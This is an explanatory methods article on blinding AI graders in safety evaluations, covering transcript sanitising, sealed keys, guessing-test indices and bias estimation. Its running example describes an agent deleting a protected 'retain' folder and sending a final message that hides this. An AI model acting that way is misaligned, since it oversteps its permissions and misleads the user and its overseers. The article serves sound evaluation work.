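A program that scores answers isn't biased by knowing the arm, and Gringras calls masking unnecessary in that case. But the program can still make more errors in one arm than in another. In a side experiment, a program that searched for answer letters counted the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I. One scaffold produced long answers beginning with phrases such as "I can determine", while another usually returned a single letter. The measured gap between them was 48 points with the bug and 15 points after Gringras fixed it. He found the bug by reading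 the prompts and responses, after a statistical check across many analysis choices had missed it.

Changing a test so that a program can score it may also change what it measures. Gringras gave five models 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. Programs scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI grader scored the open-ended ones, so the gap combines the effects of format and scoring.

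Simple rules are a poor substitute for judgement when a test has no answer key. In one analysis, a keyword rule flagged 160 of 407 intermediate responses as leaking harmful information, but an AI grader confirmed only 18. In the shared-drive example, the program should check whether the agent deleted a protected folder, and the grader should judge whether the final message misled the user.

### Remove names, metadata and scaffold traces

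The sanitising step in Gringras's protocol removes reasoning markers, remnants of tool calls, messages between agents, code blocks, formatting and text in which a model identifies itself. This works for question-and-answer tasks, where the final answer usually contains everything the grader needs. In the shared-drive run, however, the tool call is the evidence, and a grader that received only the final message would miss it and see only that the assistant had helpfully tidied a drive.

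The evaluator should delete entries that exist only because of the intervention, such as the "principles check", and keep those that record what the agent read, changed or sent. Transcripts from both arms need the same format, because a marker such as "[text removed]" that appears only in treated transcripts reveals the arm almost as well as the original text.

Evaluators can also limit identifying features when the models write their answers. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked five models for concise plain text, then removed names and model-specific formatting. Khan acknowledges that this may change how the models express their answers. In a safety test, it could also change behaviour, for example by discouraging a long warning.

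Sanitising can leave cues in place or remove evidence, so the result may depend on how much the evaluator removes. Gringras listed 29 types of analysis choice that could affect the findings, five of them about sanitising. The study's primary robustness analysis varied three choices, none of them about sanitising. An evaluator could test the effect of sanitising directly by grading the same sample after light redaction and again after heavy redaction.

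### Hide the author, not the evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured what happens when graders can't see the source material that an answer was supposed to respect. They call these graders "blind", but the term more often refers to hiding details such as an author's name to remove a source of bias. Hiding the source material takes away the grader's means of finding errors.

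In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information. In three attempts, a grader that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it. When the grader also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues had three graders check 1,100 claims with and without the source documents. They scored the graders by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims a grader flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents the graders' scores differed by at most 0.022. Paying for a better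 grader is therefore unlikely to make up for evidence that masking has removed.

The loss also shrinks the measured difference between arms. On news summaries, a grader without the article flagged 93% of false sentences but also 80% of correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%. Even with perfect masking, if those error rates applied equally to both arms, a true 5-point difference would appear as about 0.7 points without the article and 2.7 points with it.

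For the shared-drive run, the grader needs the rule against deleting "retain" folders. If, to hide the safety principles, the evaluator removes all of the agent's standing instructions, this also removes the rule. Copying the rule into the grading criterion, in the same words for both arms, solves the problem.

Giving the grader more material doesn't always help. With a correct, human-written summary beside the news article, the grader flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone, apparently because it treated anything missing from the summary as unsupported.

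If a transcript is too long, the evaluator can keep only the parts closest to the action being judged. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, graders saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source. They found 90.8% of errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms. Exact extracts are safer than summaries, since replacing the source with a faithful restatement lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665. These experiments tested factual errors and instruction following, so the figures may differ for safety judgements.

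### Neutralise telling vocabulary

The evaluator removes the phrase "In keeping with my commitment to human oversight" because it can reveal which arm the message came from and may raise the score by itself. The evaluator leaves the rest of the message unchanged, including its failure to mention that the folder was protected.

Safe runs take more care to mask. Suppose another treated agent writes, "Out of respect for human oversight, I'll wait for the records manager to approve this deletion." The masked version should read, "I'll wait for the records manager to approve this deletion." Removing the wait for approval as well, because it sounds like oversight, would erase the behaviour that made the run safe.

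A fixed list of replacements is predictable but misses paraphrases. An AI model can catch more of them, but may also soften an admission or drop a warning. The evaluator should use the chosen method on both arms, with the arm labels removed, because rewriting changes style, and earlier experiments showed that style alone can change safety verdicts.

Over-editing can hide much of a real benefit. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 20% for control runs and 15% for treated runs, and two points of that five-point difference come from treated runs that are safe only because the agent warned the user in time. If the rewriting deletes the warnings, those runs look unsafe, and the apparent rates become 20% and 17%. With the error rates from the earlier examples, the measured effect falls from 4.25 points to 2.55.

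Someone who doesn't know which arm each transcript came from can check the rewriting by listing the actions, warnings and admissions in a sample of transcripts before and after it. If the lists differ, the rewriting has changed more than vocabulary.

### Shuffle the responses and seal the key

Each transcript then gets a random identifier. Numbering control responses from 1 to 1,000 and treated ones from 1,001 to 2,000 would reveal the arm to anyone who noticed the pattern. Grading the transcripts in shuffled order also spreads any change in the grader, such as a model update halfway through, across both arms. When graders see several answers together, each grader should get its own random order, as in Khan's study.

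Neither the graders nor the people handling their scores should have access to the key that links identifiers to arms. An AI grader that can run code and open files might find the key if it is in the same folder as the transcripts. Someone outside the grading team should hold a copy, since losing the key would make the evaluation useless.

The evaluator seals the key by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. This takes seconds and doesn't reveal the contents. It also means no one can move a response to the other arm undetected after seeing the scores.

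It has to be clear when the hash was registered. According to one passage in the first version of Gringras's paper, the hash was posted to the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before scoring began. Another passage lists it among the items registered before data collection. The second account is hard to reconcile with the protocol, which assigns the identifiers to finished responses. A dated link to the registered hash would settle the question.

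### Grade in fresh contexts

The grader scores each transcript in a new request that contains no earlier transcripts or verdicts. This costs more because the evaluator pays for the same instructions each time, but a grader that sees a batch could notice that some agents share a vocabulary and start treating them as a group. The transcript should also appear in a user message, since graders can be more lenient towards actions that appear in their own previous turn.

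For the shared-drive run, the grader receives the user's request, the file rules, the list of actions and the edited message. It must also cite the action behind each violation it reports. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point.

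A model under test should not grade its own work. In the first version of his paper, Gringras stated that no model scored its own responses. The revised version, from October 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six tested models, graded 3,975 rows to validate the main grader's scores, and that 663 of those rows contained its own outputs. That is one row in six, the share expected in an even sample from six models if nobody had excluded Opus. The safest way to enforce this rule is to write it into the code that selects responses for grading.

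This overlap doesn't affect the main scores on the refusal test, which Gemini 3 Flash assigned. However, Gemini 3 Flash also scored answers by Gemini 3 Pro, so any bias toward its own model family could skew comparisons between models, though probably not between scaffolds.

Checks on the grading need masking too. Opus audited 30 open-ended answers, including some of its own, and found no sign that the main grader had been too lenient. But according to the revised version, the audit was unblinded and no human independently reviewed Opus's judgements, so the audit provides weak reassurance.

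### Lock the scores before unmasking

Once grading ends, the evaluator saves a copy of the scores that nobody can edit, along with the exact grader version and instructions. Zhang and colleagues stored scores in files that accept additions but not changes, and their software would not run if anyone had altered the grading rubric.

The evaluator must also decide in advance what to do with missing or unreadable answers. In Gringras's study, ReAct lowered Gemini's multiple-choice score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 if the analysis left them out. Someone who had already seen the results for each arm could choose the rule that gave the effect they preferred.

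Failed grading requests create a similar temptation, since an evaluator who regrades only disappointing verdicts will bias the result. Gringras had the original grader rescore about 1,000 failed requests. In a check for changes in its behaviour, that grader reproduced 98.3% of 10,870 labels.

To test the masking, graders can guess which arm each response came from before unmasking. Gringras planned this test for a 10% sample and intended to summarise the results with Bang's Blinding Index, which measures how far guesses depart from chance. The first version of the paper explains the calculation and what to do if masking failed, but the revised version leaves the details to a supplementary file. Neither version gives a result in its description of the masking protocol. Agreement between graders doesn't show that masking worked, since they may share a bias.

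Evaluators discover some mistakes only after unmasking. The revised study excludes 2,000 records in which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro. Map-reduce's overall effect stayed at −7.3 points. But the first version reported that all three scaffolds reduced sycophancy, whereas the revised version found a significant improvement only with the critic. Corrections like these are legitimate if the evaluator keeps the locked scores and publishes the results before and after each change.

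### What commit-and-reveal can prove

With a locked file, readers still have to trust the evaluator about when the grader gave its verdicts. Pardasani and Singh propose a system based on commit-and-reveal, a protocol meant to remove that need.

In the shared-drive example, the grader's verdict is "unsafe". Its software combines the verdict with a salt, a long random secret, and posts the hash of the two on a shared ledger. Without the salt, anyone could hash "safe" and "unsafe" and see which one matched. The tested model's software reveals which model it is only after the hash is posted. The grader's software then publishes the verdict and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash. If it matches, the verdict hasn't changed since the hash was posted.

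The match proves that the verdict existed before the official reveal, but not that the grader was masked. The grader may have recognised the model's style, or the operator may have put the model's name in the grading request without recording it on the ledger. An operator could also grade the same response ten times, commit all ten verdicts and reveal only the one they prefer. To prevent this, the protocol needs to set the number of commitments in advance and publish any that the operator never opens.

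Committing the key before grading would stop the evaluator from later swapping which model is matched to which response, but this commit-and-reveal procedure can't show that the verdict is accurate or that the named model wrote the response.

The record also needs a date that the evaluator doesn't control. Pardasani and Singh demonstrated their protocol on Anvil, software that developers typically use to run a private test version of the Ethereum ledger, so the demonstration shows the mechanism but doesn't provide an independent timestamp. Kumar and colleagues committed their predictions by hash in a private repository, and they acknowledge that readers can't verify the timing. For most evaluations, posting the hash in a dated public registry would provide the same evidence more cheaply than a blockchain.

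### When the outcome reveals the arm

For some interventions, a grader can guess which runs were treated from the behaviour the intervention is meant to produce. Suppose treated agents ask for approval in 40% of runs and control agents in 5%. If both arms have the same number of runs, 89% of the runs with a request for approval come from the treated arm. The evaluator can't remove these requests, because they are part of the result.

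One partial solution is to tell the grader nothing about the intervention. The grader may still notice that some agents ask for approval, but it has no reason to connect this with a treatment the evaluator hopes will work. The grader can also answer narrow questions, such as whether the agent received approval before deleting the folder, instead of giving an overall safety score.

Another option is to add a third arm whose agents ask for approval as often as the treated agents but never receive the safety principles. If the grader treats a request for approval as a sign of the intervention, it should favour this arm as well as the treated one. The extra arm raises the cost of a two-arm study by half. It also can't completely separate bias from benefit, because asking for approval may itself make the agents safer.

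### What studies disclose about their graders

The four studies that hid authors' names from AI graders made different choices about who graded and what the graders saw.

| Study | Graders | What the graders still saw | Own or related models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | Gemini 3 Flash, with Opus 4.6 for validation | The request and the sanitised response | Opus graded 663 rows of its own outputs |
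| Zhang and colleagues | Three small or older models from different companies | The type of clip and its script | 60 of 324 combinations of grader, model and clip came from the same family |
| Khan | All five tested models | Every answer to the question, side by side | Each model ranked its own answers |
| Pardasani and Singh, round without names | Seven models, three of which also wrote the answers | The response, without the author's name | No model graded its own answers |

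All four research papers could call their grading anonymous or blinded, so a reader learns little from either term alone. The papers don't show what AI companies disclose in their system cards.

Disclosing an overlap doesn't show that it was harmless. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 60 same-family combinations, the median scores didn't change. But the medians also didn't change when they removed the expected scores from the prompt, even though the average fell by 0.15 points. A check on medians could therefore miss a family bias of that size.

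A developer could disclose much more by publishing one complete grading request from each arm, before and after masking. For the shared-drive run, readers could see from the two versions that the evaluator removed the principles but kept the file rule and the delete command. The developer should also name the exact grader, say who held the key and when the scores were locked, and give the results of any masking check.

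## How to check that masking worked

Even after an evaluator removes names, metadata and revealing phrases, graders may still tell the arms apart. Clinical researchers check for this with a guessing test. After assessors have scored the outcomes, but before anyone unmasks the data, each assessor guesses which treatment a patient received or answers "don't know". In the chatbot study, graders would guess whether each response came from the treated or the control version. Gringras planned such a check for his AI graders.

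Suppose graders guess the arm of 100 responses from each version:

| Response came from | Guessed "treated" | Guessed "control" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated arm | 48 | 22 | 30 |
| Control arm | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Of the graders' 145 definite guesses, 88 (61%) were correct. This percentage leaves out "don't know" answers and combines two arms that may differ, so researchers use indices that handle these problems in different ways.

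### The James index and Bang's index

*An index for assessing blindness in a multi-centre clinical trial* (1996) introduced the James index for a trial of disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence. The index runs from 0 (no masking) to 1 (complete masking) and combines all the arms in one number. For two arms, the formula given by Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, simplifies to:

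James index = *D* + (1 − *D*) · *W* / 2

*D* is the share of answers that are "don't know". *W* is the number of wrong guesses divided by the number expected if guesses had nothing to do with the arm. The index is 1 if every answer is "don't know", 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 0 if everyone guesses correctly.

In the example, *D* is 55/200, or 0.275. Graders made 57 wrong guesses, compared with about 73 expected by chance, so *W* is about 57/73, or 0.78. The index is 0.275 + 0.725 × 0.78 / 2 = 0.56, with a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.63.

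"Don't know" answers strongly affect the James index. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which 85 of 100 people in each of two arms answer "don't know" and the other 15 all guess correctly. The index is 0.85, which looks like successful masking. But if the 30 people who guessed had done so at random, the chance that all of them would be right is about one in a billion.

Bang's index, proposed in 2004, compares correct and wrong guesses within one arm:

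Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses in the arm

The index runs from −1 (every guess wrong) to 1 (every guess correct), and 0 means equal numbers of correct and wrong guesses. If *c* and *w* are the shares of correct and wrong guesses among *n* responses, the standard error is √[(*c* + *w* − (*c* − *w*)²) / *n*].

For treated responses, the index is (48 − 22) / 100 = 0.26, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.42. For control responses, it is (40 − 35) / 100 = 0.05 (−0.12 to 0.22).

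A trial of acupuncture for nerve pain shows why Bang's index needs a separate value for each arm. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 1 and on its own would suggest that masking failed completely. But 19 of the 21 patients who received sham acupuncture also thought it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. Most patients in both arms believed they were getting the real treatment. An AI grader could likewise guess that most responses in both arms came from the treatment arm, if it associates safety principles with good behaviour and most of the responses are safe.

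### Reading the two values together

If graders couldn't tell the arms apart but tended to say "treated", Bang's index would be positive in the treated arm and equally negative in the control arm, so the two values would add up to zero. In the example they add up to 0.31 (0.08 to 0.54), so the graders detected some difference between the arms. A phrase that identified about three in ten treated responses would be enough to produce this sum.

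The data don't establish that only the treated responses reveal their arm, even though only their interval excludes zero. The difference between the two values is 0.21, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.44. The control arm's interval extends to 0.22, so the control responses could still reveal their arm to a sizeable degree.

Rules of thumb don't settle whether masking worked either. Some researchers accept a Bang's index between −0.2 and 0.2, and others allow up to 0.3 in either direction, so the treated arm passes only the looser rule. The usual cut-off for the James index is 0.5, and *A New Approach to Assess Blinding for Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Treatment* concludes that masking failed only if the whole interval is below that. The example doesn't fail by that rule. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call the cut-offs ad hoc and recommend paying more attention to the estimates and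 their intervals.

In a large trial, masking can meet every cut-off even though graders guess detectably better than chance. In one trial, cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either an AI system or a sonographer (a specialist in ultrasound scans) and guessed which had produced each one. Bang's index was 0.07 for the AI system and 0.09 for the sonographers, and the James index was 0.68. But with about 3,500 interpretations, both intervals for Bang's index excluded zero. Among the cardiologists' definite guesses, 57% were correct. Whether such a small departure from chance matters depends on how strongly the cardiologists' beliefs affected their assessments, which the guesses don't measure.

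### The clinical dispute over guessing tests

Clinical researchers disagree about whether these tests are worth doing. A patient may guess correctly because the pill has a distinctive taste, which is a failure of masking, or because the treatment visibly worked. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, defend the tests but accept that patients can recognise a highly effective drug by its effects. They quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who argued that a successful double-blind trial should lead to this kind of unmasking.

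David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, concluded that researchers should not test masking by asking clinicians to guess which treatment each patient received. His example was a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone. The masked clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better and assumed that patients who did well had received it, but aspirin turned out to be more effective. The clinicians' guesses reflected their hunches and their patients' health, so a guessing test would have provided little evidence about whether the treatment codes had leaked.

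Webster and colleagues reply that even mistaken beliefs can bias a trial if they differ between the arms. This is a good reason to record beliefs, but it only partly answers Sackett. If a clinician forms a belief after seeing that a patient has recovered, the belief can't have caused the recovery, although it might still affect later assessments.

A trial of vitamin C for colds shows why guessing tests are useful and why they are hard to interpret. Vitamin C appeared to help, but the capsules tasted sour and the placebo tasted sweet. The benefit disappeared when the investigators looked only at participants who had remained masked. Webster and colleagues treat this as a case where checking the masking prevented a false conclusion, which the difference in taste makes plausible. But if some participants guessed correctly because they had recovered quickly, leaving them out would also remove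 evidence of a real benefit.

The timing of the question also matters. Asking during the trial may prompt participants to start looking for clues. By the end, participants usually know how well they have done, and their guesses may reflect that. Webster and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between asking at six points and asking at two. This is some evidence that repeating the question does little harm, but it doesn't show that asking at all is harmless. Webster and colleagues also suggest asking people why they guessed as they did. Someone who mentions a dry mouth has probably noticed a side effect, while someone who mentions feeling better may be guessing from the benefit.

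Reporting guidelines have moved away from these tests. The 2001 version of CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials, asked how researchers had assessed the success of masking. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) dropped this request because the practice had little evidence to support it and there were doubts about its validity. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still doesn't require a test, but encourages researchers who run one to report the findings completely, with their limitations. It also asks researchers to describe how they achieved masking and any known failures, and adds that checks before a trial begins may help to prevent unmasking.

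### How much could a real safety benefit explain?

Senn's point applies to AI graders too. If the safety principles work, treated responses are safe more often, so a grader could beat chance by guessing "treated" for every safe response. But an evaluator can calculate how much this would raise the grader's accuracy.

In the chatbot example, the masked grader marks 82.25% of treated responses and 78% of control responses safe. If it guessed "treated" for every response it marked safe and "control" for the rest, Bang's index would be 0.645 in the treated arm and −0.56 in the control arm. These add up to 0.085, twice the measured effect of 4.25 percentage points. No other way of guessing from the verdict alone gives a higher total.

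The total of 0.31 in the guessing test is more than three times this limit, which suggests that graders were using something besides safety. But its interval starts at 0.08, so 100 responses per arm are not quite enough to rule out that they were using safety alone. The evaluator could collect more guesses, or look only at responses that the grader marked safe. If graders can still tell the arms apart among those, the difference in unsafe rates can't be the reason. The intervention might still have changed the safe responses themselves, for example by making the chatbot ask for approval more often.

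### Guessing tests for AI graders

AI graders avoid the timing problem because an evaluator can ask for the guess in a new request, after the grader has scored every response. The guess can't affect the scores, and the grader doesn't remember its scores, so it won't adjust the guess to justify them. The new request should contain exactly what the grader saw when scoring, since a test on shorter or cleaner text could miss a leak.

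The request to guess has to describe the two versions, which a well-masked scoring request doesn't do. A grader that is told about the safety principles only when it guesses may notice clues it had no reason to look for while scoring. This makes the test stricter than the scoring conditions, so a result close to chance is more reassuring.

It is also better to make AI graders choose an arm than to let them answer "don't know". A model may give that answer because it can't tell or because it is cautious, and a small change to the prompt could change how often each reason applies. In a trial of statins, researchers asked participants who had answered "don't know" to guess anyway. Among those who did, 48% of the statin group and 44% of the placebo group guessed that they had taken a statin, so most of them probably couldn't tell, but an evaluator can't assume the same of a model. *A simple blinding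 index for randomized controlled trials* proposes a measure that suits forced choices: the share of treated cases guessed to be treated, minus the share of control cases guessed to be treated. When nobody can answer "don't know", this equals half the sum of Bang's indices for the two arms.

Forced choices need a somewhat larger sample. Estimating Bang's index to within 0.1 takes about 385 responses per arm if graders' accuracy is close to chance. The evaluator should also vary which arm the request lists first, because some graders favour the first option.

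Asking the grader about each response several times, in separate requests, can show which responses reveal the treatment. Suppose a grader guesses correctly 63% of the time over 100 treated responses, which corresponds to a Bang's index of 0.26, and is then asked about each response five times. If 26 responses contain an obvious giveaway and the grader guesses at random on the other 74, it would be right all five times on about 28 responses. If every response instead contained the same faint clue, it would be right all five times on only about 10. The evaluator can then reread the responses that the grader always identifies and look for a shared phrase.

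If a grader model guesses the arm of each of 100 responses five times, a confidence interval that treats the guesses as 500 independent observations will be too narrow. The model may also guess the same arm for a response every time for reasons unrelated to the response's actual arm, so the evaluator should compare the number of responses the grader always gets right with the number it always gets wrong.

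The scoring model's guesses matter most, because another model may detect different cues. Adding graders from other companies can still help show how a grader identified the arm. If only one grader can do so, it may be recognising patterns its own writing shares with the tested model's, and the evaluator could replace that grader. If all of them can, the responses probably contain an obvious cue, and replacing the grader is unlikely to help.

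### Training a classifier to identify the arm

A guessing test depends on what a grader can put into an answer. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, can look for any pattern that separates the arms. Chae and colleagues used a very simple one to identify which model had made a selection of story constraints. It found the five most similar selections among the other 299 and based its prediction on which models had made them. Its accuracy was 50.7%, against 10% by chance, and at least 46.7% when it used one, three or seven similar selections instead.

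The classifier had no differences in prose style to use, so it relied entirely on differences in the models' content. Rewriting every response in a safety evaluation in the same plain style might therefore fail to hide which arm each came from, because one version of the chatbot may still give different warnings, examples or alternatives.

When the two arms are equal in size, doubling the classifier's accuracy and subtracting one gives the average of Bang's index across the arms, so 65% accuracy corresponds to 0.30. With 200 test responses, accuracy has to exceed about 57% to be clearly better than chance.

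The classifier must be tested on requests it has not seen in training, so the evaluator should put all responses to a request in either the training set or the test set. Both versions of the chatbot answer the same requests. If responses to one request are split between the sets, the training response most similar to a treated test response may be the control response to the same request. A classifier that compares responses could then do worse than chance even when the arms differ.

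A classifier is most useful before grading starts, when there is still time to improve the masking. The evaluator can train it on a pilot sample to identify the arm and see which features drive its predictions. If the strongest clue is a word like "stakeholders", the evaluator can edit it out, but a request for approval should stay because it is part of the safety outcome, even if the classifier can still identify the arm.

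### Recognition without bias, and bias without recognition

If a classifier can tell which arm a response came from, the responses contain a cue, but the grader may not use it. Chae and colleagues' classifier could compare each selection with hundreds of labelled examples, whereas the graders saw one selection at a time and showed no overall preference for their own unlabelled work.

A grader that correctly guesses the arm may not favour it. It might recognise a treated response by its vocabulary and still apply the rubric the same way to both arms. A high Bang's index therefore signals possible bias, but the measured effect could still be accurate.

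Scores can be biased even when graders guess the arm at close to chance. A grader can respond to a cue without being able to report it or connect it with an arm. For example, if apologies make answers seem safer and are more common in one arm, they will bias the comparison even if the grader can't guess which arm that is. A classifier might detect the difference in wording, but it couldn't show how much the wording changes the scores.

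The size of a leak gives a rough idea of how much it could bias the measured effect. In the chatbot example, showing the grader every arm label added 2.25 points to the measured effect because the grader became more lenient towards treated responses. If the grader could identify only three in ten treated responses, and was equally lenient towards those, the leak would add about 0.7 points. This estimate assumes that recognising a phrase affects the grader as much as reading a label. To test this, the evaluator has to change what the grader sees and compare the scores.

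## How to estimate the bias in a particular evaluation

A crossed design measures the bias directly. The same grader scores every response twice, once masked and once unmasked, in separate requests. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) used this design to test whether graders rate the same answer differently when they also see responses from the answering agent's peers.

The evaluator first has to decide what the unmasked version will contain. Adding the arm's name to the masked transcript measures the effect of that label alone. Using the original transcript, with its file names, log entries and framework vocabulary, measures the effect of everything that masking removed. This is closer to an ordinary evaluation, but if masking also removed evidence, the bias estimate will include the effect of losing it. The evaluator should send masked and unmasked requests in mixed order to the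 same version of the grader.

### A worked example

In a smaller version of the chatbot study, both chatbots answer the same 400 requests and the grader gives 1,600 verdicts:

| | Control (400) | Treated (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked unsafe, masked | 88 | 71 |
| Marked unsafe, unmasked | 88 | 62 |
| Changed from unsafe to safe when unmasked | 8 | 12 |
| Changed from safe to unsafe when unmasked | 8 | 3 |

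The odds ratio is (71 / 329) ÷ (88 / 312) = 0.77 with masked grading and (62 / 338) ÷ (88 / 312) = 0.65 with unmasked grading. Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of odds ratios (ROR) of 0.85. Unmasking raised the measured effect from 4.25 to 6.5 percentage points through a net change of nine verdicts in the treated arm, or 2.25% of that arm.

With several graders, or prompts that vary in difficulty, a logistic regression can estimate the same quantity:

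logit P(unsafe) = grader + prompt + arm + unmasked + arm × unmasked

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The grader term accounts for how strict each grader is, and the prompt term for how often each request leads to unsafe verdicts. "Arm" is 1 for treated responses and 0 for control, and "unmasked" is 1 when the grader can see the cues. Their product is 1 only for treated responses in unmasked grading.

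The two arms' log odds differ by the arm coefficient in masked grading, and by the arm coefficient plus the coefficient on the product (the interaction) in unmasked grading. The "unmasked" coefficient applies to both arms, so it cancels. The interaction is therefore the unmasked log odds ratio minus the masked one, and its exponential is the ROR. Here the interaction is −0.43 − (−0.27) = −0.16, so the ROR is 0.85.

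Prompt terms can change the ROR a lot. In the extreme case, where every response has its own term, the estimate depends only on verdicts that changed, and the ROR becomes (3 / 12) ÷ (8 / 8) = 0.25. That figure describes the odds for a given response, while 0.85 describes the arms as a whole. To compare a result with the medical RORs, the evaluator should use the fitted model to predict the four unsafe rates and calculate the ROR from those.

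### An interval from resampled prompts

A bootstrap shows how much the estimate depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. The evaluator draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and keeps all four verdicts for each. The evaluator then recalculates the ROR, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

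In this example, the interval for the ROR is about 0.71 to 1.02, assuming changes in one arm are unrelated to changes in the other. The estimated bias added to the measured effect is 2.25 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 5.0. This single round doesn't establish that unmasking biased the comparison, but it doesn't rule out a bias larger than the effect measured by masked graders. About 1,000 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting an ROR of 0.85.

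Keeping the four verdicts together matters because most of them don't change. Treating masked and unmasked verdicts as coming from different responses would give an interval of 0.52 to 1.40.

The same applies when several graders score each response. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten graders compare preferred responses with rejected ones. They drew thousands of samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it counted each pair once.

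Near-duplicate prompts should also be resampled together. Crayton's 300 matched cases contained only 112 different questions, so the bootstrap resampled questions instead of cases. Margalit and colleagues resampled each question with all its scores, but warn that their intervals may still be too narrow because some questions were paraphrases of others.

### The noise floor

Some verdicts would have changed even if the evaluator had added nothing to the request. To find out how many, the evaluator sends each masked request again, unchanged. The share of verdicts that change is the noise floor.

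If repetition changes 4% of verdicts, it changes 16 in each arm. Unmasking changed 16 control verdicts and 15 treated ones, which is no more than repetition alone would change. The evidence of bias is the direction of the changes in the treated arm, which split 12 to three. Two identical rounds are interchangeable, so noise is equally likely to move verdicts either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That calculation covers only the treated arm. The interval for the ROR still includes 1 because it also allows for chance in the control arm.

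*JudgeSense* (2026) used repetition as a control in this way to measure the effect of rewording a grader's instructions. It compared how often a grader agreed with itself across two wordings with how often it did so when the same wording was repeated. Rewording changed verdicts more than repetition did, especially when graders gave ratings instead of choosing between answers.

A grader's temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested whether setting it to zero eliminates noise, as evaluators often assume, using safety-evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software didn't set a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0, and verdicts on some borderline items disagreed in up to about half of 20 identical runs.

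Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the grader choose the most probable word every time, reduced inconsistent verdicts but didn't eliminate them. Across 690 requests to models from two providers, Tamba found that one or two of seven borderline items still received inconsistent verdicts. Seven borderline items can't show how common inconsistency is in a full evaluation. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, no longer let users set a temperature.

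*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports rates from larger tests, though these measured general answer quality, not safety. Four graders ran ten times at temperature zero on one cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while the least stable grader changed up to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5%, but about 40% among items on which its verdict changed at least once. An evaluator therefore has to measure the noise floor for the particular grader and material. It will probably be higher for a safety test with many borderline responses.

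Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and a bootstrap that resamples both prompts and runs. If nearly all the disagreement in the chatbot example were noise, five runs in each condition would narrow the interval to about 0.79 to 0.92. The interval would narrow less if the label changed verdicts on the same few responses in every run, because more runs don't reduce variation between prompts.

Repeating the scoring with the same grader reduces noise but not bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that each grader was strict or lenient by nearly the same amount at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Averaging a grader's repeated scores made the estimate more precise but left it too low or too high.

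Reading the verdicts that changed is also worthwhile. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether processing requests in batches alters a model's refusals. Automated scoring flagged 63 changes, but a manual review found that 17 were real and the rest were scoring errors.

### Estimating grader bias and the study's effect together

Evaluators usually validate a grader first and then analyse the study as if its scores were correct. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, developed at UK AISI, that combines the two steps. It uses Bayesian generalised linear models, a family that includes the logistic regression above. These models predict a score from a weighted sum of factors, and the Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each weight.

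In one of their examples, a hypothetical researcher wants to know which of two language models answers open-ended questions better. She and an AI grader both score every answer from 1 to 10. The statistical model has one coefficient for the grader and another for the language model, so a single analysis estimates both how much stricter the AI grader is and which language model scores higher. Adding a coefficient for each pairing of grader and language model can show whether a grader favors models from its own family. To use the framework for a masking study, the evaluator would replace the two language models with the two arms and add the "unmasked" and interaction terms.

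With several graders, a hierarchical version treats each grader's bias as a draw from a shared distribution, so the estimate for a grader with few scores moves closer to the group average. If the interaction varies between graders in the same way, the analysis estimates both the average effect of unmasking and how much that effect varies between graders.

The framework can also separate noise from systematic disagreement. In one dataset, human and AI graders agreed less than chance would predict. Agreement rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues adjusted for each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement was systematic. All their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about real graders.

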